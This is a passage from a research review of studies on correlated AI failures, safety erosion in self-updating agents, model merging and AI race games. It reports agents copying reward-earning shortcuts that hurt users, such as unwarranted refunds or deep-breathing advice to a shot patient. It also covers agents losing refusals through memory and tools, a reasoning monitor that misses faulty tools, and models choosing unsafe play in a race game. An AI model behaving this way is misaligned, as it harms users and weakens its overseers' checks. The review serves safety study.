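Kim and colleagues also tested how shared judgements would affect a job market. They had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. With the models' rankings, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so careful human recruiters would also have rejected many of them everywhere.

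The figure of 1.4 effective systems comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question, and the price combines their beliefs. This works well if the traders' errors are independent. Begin and colleagues used small models from four developers. Their questions came from a benchmark of common misconceptions, and each offered one true and one false answer.

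Runs of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68. Between different models it was 0.40, so ten traders with that correlation would count as about 2.2 independent traders. A market of ten copies of one model got 68 percent of the questions right, no better than a single copy, and using forty copies made no difference. Using models from different developers therefore helped, but much less than it would have if their errors had been independent. The correlations may be lower on subjects other than popular misconceptions, which models that learned from the same websites are especially likely to share.

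The forecasting errors of larger commercial models were even more strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The result hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. For comparison, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

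Surprising events account for part of the 0.77, because they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, even forecasters who haven't consulted each other or learned from the same material. A fair comparison would need people and models to forecast the same events, but the human figures come from other research. The models are also several generations old.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 more recent models and adjusted for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. They then subtracted the agreement expected from each model's error rate and from how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers. Most pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict,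 but the excess was modest, averaging about 14 percent of the largest possible.

Tieman and Markou also wanted to predict which pairs of models would fail together without testing them on every task. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. Similarity in meaning between two models' answers was a weak predictor of shared failure, and a measure based on file compression was a better one. A compression program shortens text by finding repeated patterns, so if two models write in similar patterns, their answers take up less space when compressed together. After Tieman and Markou corrected for how often each character appeared, the pairs with the most different patterns had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs.

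The relationship had the same direction on all ten benchmarks, but it was weak, with a correlation of −0.22 after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning. A buyer could use the measure to avoid obviously similar models, but not to show that two models fail independently, because even the pairs that differed most shared more failures than expected by chance.

### AI judges that share the mistakes they should catch

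The argument that many AIs could keep one another in check depends on the critics making different mistakes from the systems they check. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this by having nine models judge whether written answers from 39 models were correct, without showing the judges the right answers. They then compared the judges' marks with how similar each model was to its judge on a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

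All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of those from one of Meta's Llama models. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model got 51 percent correct and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent. Judges also favoured similar models from other families, and the preference remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for differences in the models' accuracy.

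Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge by treating its answers as the answer key and marking other models against them. When another model made the same mistake as the judge, the mistake counted as correct, so weaker models scored higher than they should have. Models better than the judge scored lower than they should have, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake.

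This second effect is a particular problem for specialised learners, whose judges would usually be weaker in the field than the systems they assessed. Such a judge may miss real faults and report ones that don't exist. Frozen versions of a dominant learner would be closer to it in ability, but they would probably share more of its mistakes than a model from another developer. The correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model gives a rough idea of how little independence these frozen versions might have as judges.

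Goel and colleagues also found an advantage in using different models for training. In each of 12 pairs, a small model labelled examples and a larger one then trained on them. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had been less alike at the start, probably because each had learned things that the other had not. A firm that trained its learner only on the judgements of earlier versions of that learner would lose some of this benefit.

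### Programs written independently

Software engineers have studied the same problem for decades. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output. The method relies on the teams making independent mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 programmers who did not communicate, and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

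Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used the original specification, for a program that uses the positions of points on a radar to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Five coding tools running 23 models wrote versions in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed an entry test. Ron and colleagues then ran all 48 on a million random inputs.

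Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would have been expected if their failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Different models made this mistake in all three languages.

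Voting still greatly reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three that voted failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group of three failed on 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that two shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 programming contest problems. A single program that passed a short entry test was fully correct 88 percent of the time. Voting raised this to 90 percent with three programs and 91 percent with five, which was about 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved only about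 a quarter of the possible improvement.

However, groups of five programs from one model were fully correct 94 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for mixed groups. This is probably because the best models supplied more of the programs that passed the entry test. One very good system can therefore be more reliable than a varied set that includes weaker ones, even though it gains less from a second opinion. The same could be true of a dominant learner if its rivals were far behind.

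Asking a model to be creative, or to reason step by step, hardly affected which tests its programs failed. Changing the programming language had a small effect, and changing the model had the largest. Programs failed together more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, than on ordinary ones. This is a problem for safety, because backups matter most in situations nobody planned for.

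In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) paired programs from 14 models with each other and with programs that people had written before language models existed. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same input. Pairing improved reliability, especially when the two programs came from different sources, though the benefit depended on the task, programming language and model settings. In practice, someone would also need a way to tell which answer was right when the two programs disagreed.

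### Whether more capable models fail in more similar ways

If better models make more similar mistakes, having several of them will give less protection as AI improves. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same in all three of their data sets.

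Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs. The strongest models they tested had the most distinctive failures, and pairs of weak models had some of the most similar failures. The researchers suggest that strong models avoid simple mistakes that weak ones share.

The difference may come from the tests, since a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers and a program can fail in many ways. Errors in the benchmark could also produce the first result. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the true answer and be marked as sharing a mistake. Difficult questions also make up more of what accurate models get wrong, which could make their errors more alike, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. The evidence so far does not support a general claim that progress makes models fail together.

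### Whether specialisation would make errors independent

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then train it further to be useful, for example by rewarding it when it completes a task. Sutskever attributes the resemblance among models to shared pre-training data. He told Patel that differences start to emerge in the later training, because each company designs its own. He also thought competition would encourage variety, because an AI that could see its rivals trying one approach would have a reason to try another.

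If he is right, specialised learners should become less alike as they gain experience, even if they started from the same base model. The results above fit the first half of his view, since models from different companies share many mistakes. They give less support to the second half, because Goel and colleagues found that the tendency of better models to make similar mistakes was stronger in models that had been further trained to follow instructions.

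Begin and colleagues measured the effect of preference training, a kind of later training that teaches a model to favour whichever of two answers people or other models prefer. In the openly published model Tulu 3, it raised the correlation between errors in separate runs from 0.56 to 0.80, and in a larger version from 0.47 to 0.75. This makes copies of one model more alike, which would weaken any plan to have copies check each other. But these results don't show whether two companies' preference training would make their models more alike or less, which is the subject of Sutskever's claim.

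The studies described here mostly compare general models, so they can't separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size, data and design. A better test would train copies of one base model for different jobs and measure how often they still made the same mistakes.

Models that learn from different cases could make more independent errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines several models that learn from one set of data. If the data contain no examples of a rare group of people, every model may fail on that group, and training more models on the same data will not help. Suppose the group makes up one person in a thousand, and five hospitals' systems all learn from the same 1,000 patients. There is about a 37 percent chance that none of those patients belongs to the group, in which case all five systems may treat its members wrongly.

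If each system learned from its own 1,000 patients, the chance that none of the five had data on the group would fall to about 0.7 percent. A single model that learned from all 5,000 patients would have the same chance of missing the group. The separate systems would be worse for patients who could use only one hospital, because the chance that at least one of the five lacked data on the group would be about 90 percent. Separate learning is therefore better than sharing a small data set, but pooling all the data may be better still for avoiding gaps in knowledge. However, any mistake the pooled model learns reaches every hospital.

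*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes independence as a property of a pair of systems. Buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee it, because even when the firms have separate owners, staff and budgets, their models may have learned from the same text, descend from the same base model or use the same tools. Ghanem argues that conventional checking software and mathematical proofs can be better partners for an AI than another AI because they work differently, though only for the kinds of fault they cover.

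Ghanem uses a formula from research on software reliability to show why this matters. Let b be the chance that one system makes a mistake on a given task and t the chance that a second system misses it. The chance that a mistake gets past both is

(average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the tasks that are hard for one system are also hard for the other. Suppose one task in ten is hard, and the failure rates b and t are both 55 percent on hard tasks and 5 percent on easy ones. Each system then fails on 10 percent of all tasks. If their failures were unrelated, 1 percent of tasks would end in an unnoticed mistake. Instead, 3.25 percent do, even though the systems have no contact and neither copies the other. The same tasks are likely to be hard for systems that learned from the same material, which raises the figure further.

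### What question-and-answer tests leave out

Most of these studies give every model the same questions, but specialised learners in different fields would rarely face the same ones. The correlations of 0.40 and 0.77 therefore can't be used in the ten-field example. They apply more directly to several systems in one field, where one is meant to check another or take over from it.

The important question across fields is whether one cause could disrupt many systems in the same week. A faulty update to a shared base model could do this, as could an attack that works on every model built from it. An outage at a cloud company can stop systems that have never made the same mistake. Benchmarks don't include these events, so two models could make very different errors on a benchmark and still fail on the same day.

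Benchmarks also count every wrong answer equally, though a wrong dose in a hospital is far more serious than a wrong date in a history quiz. Most of their questions are ones that models often get wrong, while safety engineers worry about failures that happen once in a million cases. The missile experiment is closer to measuring such rare failures, because most of its programs failed on fewer than one input in a thousand and still shared mistakes. But it used a single specification and random inputs, unlike the inputs a system would face in a real emergency.

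A deployed system does more than answer isolated questions. It may notice and correct a mistake, or build on it for days. Tieman and Markou tested models without tools or memory, and say that tools and memory could make models' failures either more or less alike. The studies also used models with fixed weights. Continual learners would keep changing, and the errors they acquired during use might be quite different from those they had at release.

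Nor would these tests reveal a secret loyalty, which two models could share even if they made different mistakes in chemistry.

Ghanem suggests that firms could measure, on real work, how often a checking system misses mistakes made by the system it supervises, and compare this with how often it misses mistakes that someone planted independently. If the checker misses 30 percent of the first kind and 10 percent of the second, the ratio is 3, so the two systems share blind spots. A ratio of 1 would mean they are independent for that kind of mistake. With continual learners, firms would have to repeat the measurement for each new version.

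## Experiments on what learning after release does to safety

A continual learner can pick up new mistakes, and it can also lose some of the safe behaviour its developer trained into it, such as refusing harmful requests, protecting private information and asking before it takes a risky step. This weakening through later learning is called safety erosion, and it can happen even when everything the system learns is harmless.

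### How harmless lessons make a system less safe

Catastrophic forgetting can affect a model's refusals as well as its skills, because training for a new job rewards doing that job well and usually doesn't test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

Refusals seem easy to overwrite. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites research showing that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answers, and that training on 100 harmful examples can undo it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model learns from far more text in pre-training than in safety training. Further training therefore tends to pull the model back towards how it behaved before safety training.

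Consulting notes about its earlier work can also make a system less safe, even if its weights don't change. The notes mostly record how to get things done and rarely when to stop. They can also record bad shortcuts. If a customer service agent gives someone a refund and gets a high rating, it may conclude that it should offer everyone a refund.

Many agents also write small programs, or tools, and keep them for later. A fault in a saved tool recurs every time the agent uses it, and a tool that was safe for one job may be unsafe for another. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and concluded that initially harmless information can become unsafe when a system keeps it for longer, gives it more authority or applies it more widely than the original situation justified. For example, an assistant might note that one client wants invoices paid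 quickly, turn the note into a rule for all clients, and then write a program that pays invoices without asking.

### Agents that learn from their own work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that changed by training their own weights, adding to their memory, making tools, or reorganising their workflow (the sequence of steps they follow).

Models that trained themselves on programming exercises they had invented became less safe. Shao and colleagues tested two of them every ten steps during 200 steps of training, and safety fell gradually. An agent that operates a computer had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself, but did neither afterwards. Extra safety training restored little of the lost safety, raising one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent.

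Shao and colleagues tested the effect of memory on a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights. The agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote notes summarising the strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code without these notes and 54.4 percent with them. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent.

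They also wrote 40 short work histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 percent of these cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied whatever had earned good ratings in the past, even when it was bad for the user or the business. One medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. None of the models did anything unsafe without the histories. But the researchers wrote the histories to make a bad shortcut look successful, so the result doesn't show how often real work would teach models to take such shortcuts.

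In a longer simulation, a customer service agent handled 100 rounds of requests. It behaved safely until around round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed shortly after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The result suggests that a single event can change an agent that learns through notes, but it is more an illustration than a measurement because the researchers used only ten test questions.

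In the experiment on tools, eight models each did 25 pairs of tasks. The first task gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second was a similar task with a security risk. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 percent of the time. In about half of these failures, the saved tool was itself faulty, an ordinary programming mistake that the agent repeated by reusing the tool. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks.

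Changing the workflow did harm in a less obvious way. Shao and colleagues let a program improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds, and the share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. In the new workflow, the agent wrote three answers and combined them into the best one. When the request was harmful, the most detailed answer was often also the most dangerous.

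Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, examined whether harmless experience alone can cause the decline. They gave seven models a memory, kept the weights fixed, and had them do only harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated home. In every test, all seven models carried out more harmful requests after gaining this experience.

A longer prompt can also make a model less careful, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of 100 harmful browser tasks that each carried out.

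| Model | No experience | With notes from harmless tasks | With extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the notes therefore caused most of the increase. The increases were smaller on a larger set of web tasks, between about 2 and 7 percentage points. Agents that consulted more notes at a time also behaved less safely.

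Zhao and colleagues then had people read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. Most often, the notes had taught the agent a general routine for finishing tasks, or an action that is dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting something. In other cases, the notes had mainly taught it to format its answer correctly, so it completed a harmful task it would otherwise have failed. This explained 39 percent of Claude's switches in the simulated home. Part of the measured decline in safety therefore reflects greater competence rather than weaker caution, though the harm is the same either way.

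In most runs, harmful behaviour increased early and then stayed high. In the longest run, which covered more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, the rate of harmful behaviour rose slightly, from about 52 to 55 percent. A system would take far more than 800 steps in a year of work.

Real users would sometimes make harmful requests, so an agent's notes would include those too. When Zhao and colleagues added notes of refusals, GPT-4o behaved more safely but completed fewer harmless tasks. Adding notes of harmful tasks that the agent had carried out made it even less safe than it had been without them.

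An agent rarely does the same task in the same way twice, so a change in its behaviour could be partly luck. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each agent that could update itself with a twin that used the same model but could not. The agents worked as personal assistants to an imaginary person whose emails, calendar, bank records and health records filled 89 files. Over five ordinary tasks, the self-updating agent could rewrite its instructions, its way of handling memory or its tools. It then faced five safety tests with updating switched off. Das and colleagues ran 48 such sequences with each of Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

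Learning made the agents more useful. They completed 47 percent of the tasks in the safety tests, compared with 36 percent for their twins. But they also behaved unsafely in 316 of the 720 tests (44 percent), while the twins never did. The zero is largely a result of the method, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the twin passed and the updated agent failed. Across all versions of the tasks tried during the search, updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and the twins failed 833 (24 percent). Even this may exaggerate the difference, since the search involved repeatedly revising the tests to find failures that learning had caused. The experiment is good evidence that updating can cause unsafe behaviour, but it can't show how often this would happen in normal use.

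Agents that had changed their tools or skills failed most often, in 56 percent of the final tests. One had written a tool that removed private details only on request, instead of by default. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. With Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 unsafe answers and wrongly stopped 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 percent of the unsafe answers from agents that had changed their instructions or memory, but only 55 percent from those that had changed their tools. A faulty tool can do harm while the agent's reasoning looks normal.

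### Keeping safe behaviour during learning

If later training makes a model forget its safety training, methods for preventing forgetting should help. Alssum, Itani and colleagues tested six such methods in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025). They gave LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, safety training and then trained it on a new task. The model answered 66 percent of harmful requests after ordinary training on harmless maths problems, but only 6 percent after training on film reviews, so the damage depends a lot on what a model learns.

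The most reliable method was a form of replay. The developer keeps a few hundred harmful requests, together with the outputs that the safe model gave for them, and mixes these into the new training. The model then learns to minimise

(error on the new task) + λ × (difference from the stored outputs)²

where λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. With replay, the model answered only 0.5 percent of harmful requests after the maths training. It solved 22.0 percent of the maths problems, compared with 24.8 percent after ordinary training. Another method, which protects the individual weights that seem most important for safety, left the model answering 45 percent of harmful requests.

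Alssum and colleagues also tried a harder case in which one training example in ten was harmful. They then measured how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Training method | Harmful requests answered | The same, with twice as much harmful material | Maths problems solved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7% | 83.3% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
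| Replay of stored outputs | 2.3% | 3.5% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| Alternating safety and maths training | 1.8% | 3.9% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Staying close to the safe model's internal activity | 2.7% | 55.6% | 20.4% | 3.0% |

The last method looks best until the amount of harmful material doubles, when it fails. The two methods that still work make the model refuse about one in six of the harmless requests. This would be a serious problem for some specialists. A pharmacist has to ask about lethal doses and a security engineer about ways to break into a network, so their firms would be under pressure to weaken such protection.

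A continual learner would learn many things in turn, and the damage to safety can add up. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then programming. They scored its safety out of 100 on refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and avoiding bias. With ordinary training, the score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6.

The paper's own method, SafeAnchor, uses 500 examples to find the directions in which changes to the weights would most affect safe behaviour. If g is the change that the new training would make and Πg is the part of it that lies in those directions, the model receives roughly g − Πg. The method relaxes this rule where it would interfere too much with learning. After training on each field, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and retrains it briefly if its refusals have dropped by more than 5 percent.

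With SafeAnchor, the safety score was still 85.2 after training in three fields, and the order of the fields hardly affected it. Performance in the new fields was 61.4, compared with 62.7 after ordinary training, and each training step took about 18 percent longer. The safety score doesn't penalise refusals of harmless requests, so a high score doesn't rule out the problem that Alssum and colleagues found. A separate test of conversation quality showed no decline.

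Bach and colleagues looked at the training examples instead. Some examples call for much larger changes to the weights than others, often because they demand a very short answer where the model would normally write a long one, and these did the most damage to safety. The researchers therefore trained three models on only the 20 percent of examples that called for changes of about average size, in successive stages covering general instructions, maths, medicine and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 37 to 10 percent for one model, from 44 to 18 percent for another and from 17 to 6 percent for the third. Performance on the tasks stayed the same or improved.

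This method needs no safety examples, but it takes 51 percent more computation. It might also work poorly for continual learners, because designs such as Google's Titans learn most from surprising input, which this method would probably discard.

The three studies of remedies used models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that larger models tend more strongly to revert to their pre-training behaviour, so the remedies may work less well on them. The researchers also chose the training material and could test the model after each stage, but a system that learns continuously while in use has no such stages.

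These studies also measure safety mainly by whether a model refuses requests it should obviously refuse. A hospital's system might still refuse to explain how to make a poison after it had learned to send patients home too early. The tests by Das and colleagues come closer to detecting this kind of fault, because they include leaks of private information and actions without permission.

### Merging what separate copies have learned

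With pooled learning, a firm has to combine lessons from many copies, and some of those lessons may be bad. One common merging method starts from a base model with weights θ₀. If training for one job produces weights θ₁, the difference θ₁ − θ₀ is what the model learned. The firm can scale the differences from several jobs and add them to θ₀ to get a single model without further training.

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular merging methods in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* and found that the merged model picks up both the expertise and the unsafe behaviour of its source models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model can also be unsafe in ways that none of its sources were, so testing each copy before the merge would not be enough to show that the merged model is safe.

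Merging favours some lessons over others. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a Gemma model to recognise harmful requests and another to refuse them. They merged the two copies in four ways, and each time the merged model refused harmful requests but largely lost the ability to recognise them. The refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much, so it overrode the other skill. In the same way, a lesson that changes the weights a lot could override one that changes them less but matters for safety. This experiment used a model with only a billion weights, and larger models may have more room for both skills.

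Federated learning resembles pooled learning more closely. Many organisations train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a central developer, who combines them. In tests for *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), the shared model became significantly less safe when a fifth of the participants were malicious. The malicious changes looked different from the rest, so the developer could filter many of them out. Unintentional harm may be harder to filter out. *FedDetox* (2026) warns that ordinary private data, such as emails written in anger, could weaken the shared model's safeguards.

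Copies can also pool written notes. *MemRL* (2026) discusses a shared memory that would let each agent immediately use what the others had learned. In *CoMem* (2026), agents keep private notes, and a lesson enters the shared memory only after it has proved useful several times with different agents. That should keep out flukes such as the refund that earned a high rating. But in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the notes that made agents less safe came from harmless tasks and helped with such tasks, so a check for usefulness alone would let them through.

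Repairs can also spread through merging. Training a model to be an expert in one field often makes it less safe. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues repaired such models by merging in the weight changes that safety training had produced elsewhere. The experts became safer and remained about as good at their fields. *SafeMERGE* describes a more selective method, which merges in layers from a safe model only where the expert's own layers have drifted away from safe behaviour. By contrast, in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging two models back towards their base models made them more likely to produce toxic text, because the base models had never learned to avoid it.

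Chen and colleagues note that one successful attack proves a weakness, but a repair has to work everywhere the bad lesson might have spread, so it is harder to show that a repair is complete. A lesson in the shared weights may already have shaped notes, rules and tools, which would remain after the weights were corrected. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing these notes, rules and tools, or on whether a fault returns once learning resumes.

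### Faults and repairs in the two markets

Nobody has run these experiments on competing firms or on a system that does every job, so applying them to the two markets requires inference.

Specialised learners would probably lose safety unevenly, since the contrast between maths and film reviews suggests that learning some fields does much more damage than learning others. This should make it less likely that many specialists fail in the same way at once. But their faults would not be entirely independent, because all seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested shifted towards acting instead of refusing. Someone who wanted help with a crime could also try each specialist in turn and would need only one that no longer refused.

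Each specialised firm would have to find and repair its own faults. Replay requires safety examples and the outputs of the original safe model, which a firm that rents its base model may not have. The extra computing costs money, and a firm in a close race might skip it. If the firms shared a base model, its supplier could publish one set of weight changes that restores safe behaviour, and every firm could merge it in. The firms would still need to test the result, since each would have changed the model in its own way.

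A dominant learner would have to protect its safe behaviour through far more learning. In a test with five fields, the safety score with SafeAnchor fell by about two points per field. At that rate, it would fall from 91 to about 50 after twenty fields. This extrapolation is rough, and a firm might avoid the problem by training on all the fields together. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a long series of fields could use up the directions in which the weights can change without affecting safety.

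Pooling also spreads a bad lesson further. Suppose a firm has 1,000 copies at work, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of learning something dangerous. If the copies learn separately and nobody checks them, about 37 will pick up a dangerous lesson in a year, and each will affect one workplace. If the firm pools their learning and its checks stop 99 percent of dangerous lessons, there is still about a 31 percent chance that at least one will get through in a year and reach all 1,000 workplaces. On average, pooling would put about ten times as many copies at risk, even with these checks. The checks would have to stop 99.9 percent of dangerous lessons for the two averages to be equal.

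This example uses invented numbers, assumes that merging passes a bad lesson on intact, and ignores the time it takes to find and fix a fault. A thousand workplaces with the same fault are likely to notice it sooner than one, and a single update can then correct every copy. In this example, pooling would do less total harm if the firm repaired faults more than ten times as fast. It would still do more harm if a fault stayed hidden or caused a disaster on the first day.

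If a specialised firm pooled learning among its own customers, a bad lesson could reach every hospital it supplied, but not the banks and power stations that use other firms' systems.

The quickest repair is usually to restore an earlier version. For a specialist, this means losing a few weeks of learning in one field. A dominant learner would lose what it had learned in every job since the fault entered, including corrections to other faults. Its owner would therefore have a strong reason to wait until they were sure the fault was serious, and the faulty version would keep working everywhere in the meantime.

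## Experiments and surveys on how competitors behave

A firm in a close race has a reason to skip the safety work that continual learning requires. The race models predict when a firm would skip it, but they assume that decision-makers calculate correctly. Researchers have begun to test how people and AI systems actually behave in these races.

### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, strangers met online in pairs, and each ran a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They also earned a few points each round.

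| Player's choice | Points if the rival plays safe | Points if the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was

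maximum risk × share of the winner's choices that were unsafe

The winner's maximum chance of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A company that lost the race kept its few points and faced no such risk.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always play safe tie and get 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe also tie, but can expect only 6.8 points each. But a player who plays unsafe just once against a rival who never does wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points. So even when the risk is this high, each player gains by being slightly less careful than the other, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

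The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. From the second round on, participants played unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent.

Two predictions the researchers made before collecting the data did not hold. They had expected people to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and they had expected attitude to risk, measured by each person's choice of one of six gambles, to affect how often people played unsafe. People did play unsafe more often at 10 percent, but the researchers added that group later, and about 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the group at 60 percent. Once the researchers allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in unsafe play could have been chance.

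In the experiment, the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. The odds that someone played unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. If firms respond in the same way, one careless developer could make the others careless, and a market with more firms is more likely to include a careless developer. But players saw each other's choices after every round, whereas firms seldom know how carefully a rival works and might react to rumours instead.

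The evidence for the effect in the experiment's title is weaker. If both players had just played safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate was barely statistically significant, and a similar analysis that ignored people's first moves gave a smaller estimate that was not significant. Among players who had just played unsafe, those who were behind were no more likely to do so again. The effect is hard to measure because unsafe choices put people ahead, so the leaders include many who take risks anyway. The researchers found both this effect and the response to the rival's last move by exploring the data after their main predictions had failed, so both need testing in a new experiment.

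A game like this can show how people respond to a particular set of incentives. These participants often accepted a danger to themselves to keep up. But in the game a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a real catastrophe could also hurt rivals and the public. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether a sole developer would be more careful.

The results suggest caution about models in which behaviour changes sharply at some level of danger. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a model of this game in which players adopt whichever of four simple strategies has the highest payoff. At its main setting, the model predicts unsafe play 99 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent of the time when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. People, however, behaved almost identically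 at maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent.

### Language models in the same race

Companies may eventually let AI systems make some of these decisions. Pham and colleagues therefore had language models play the same game, with the same model running both companies. The two researchers behind the human experiment also worked on this one.

Over the first five rounds, the seven models compared with people played unsafe between 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) and 83 percent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) of the time. People did so 56 percent of the time. The table shows how often five of the models played unsafe at each level of risk, based on ten races per level. The figures for people leave out the first round.

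| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most strongly to the risk. It played unsafe in nearly every round when the risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent.

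On average, GPT-5.4-nano behaved much like people, but it made its choices differently. People responded mainly to the rival's last move, but that move hardly helped to predict GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Among the models, only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly resembled people in this respect. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was, while the choices of two Gemini models depended more on the maximum risk.

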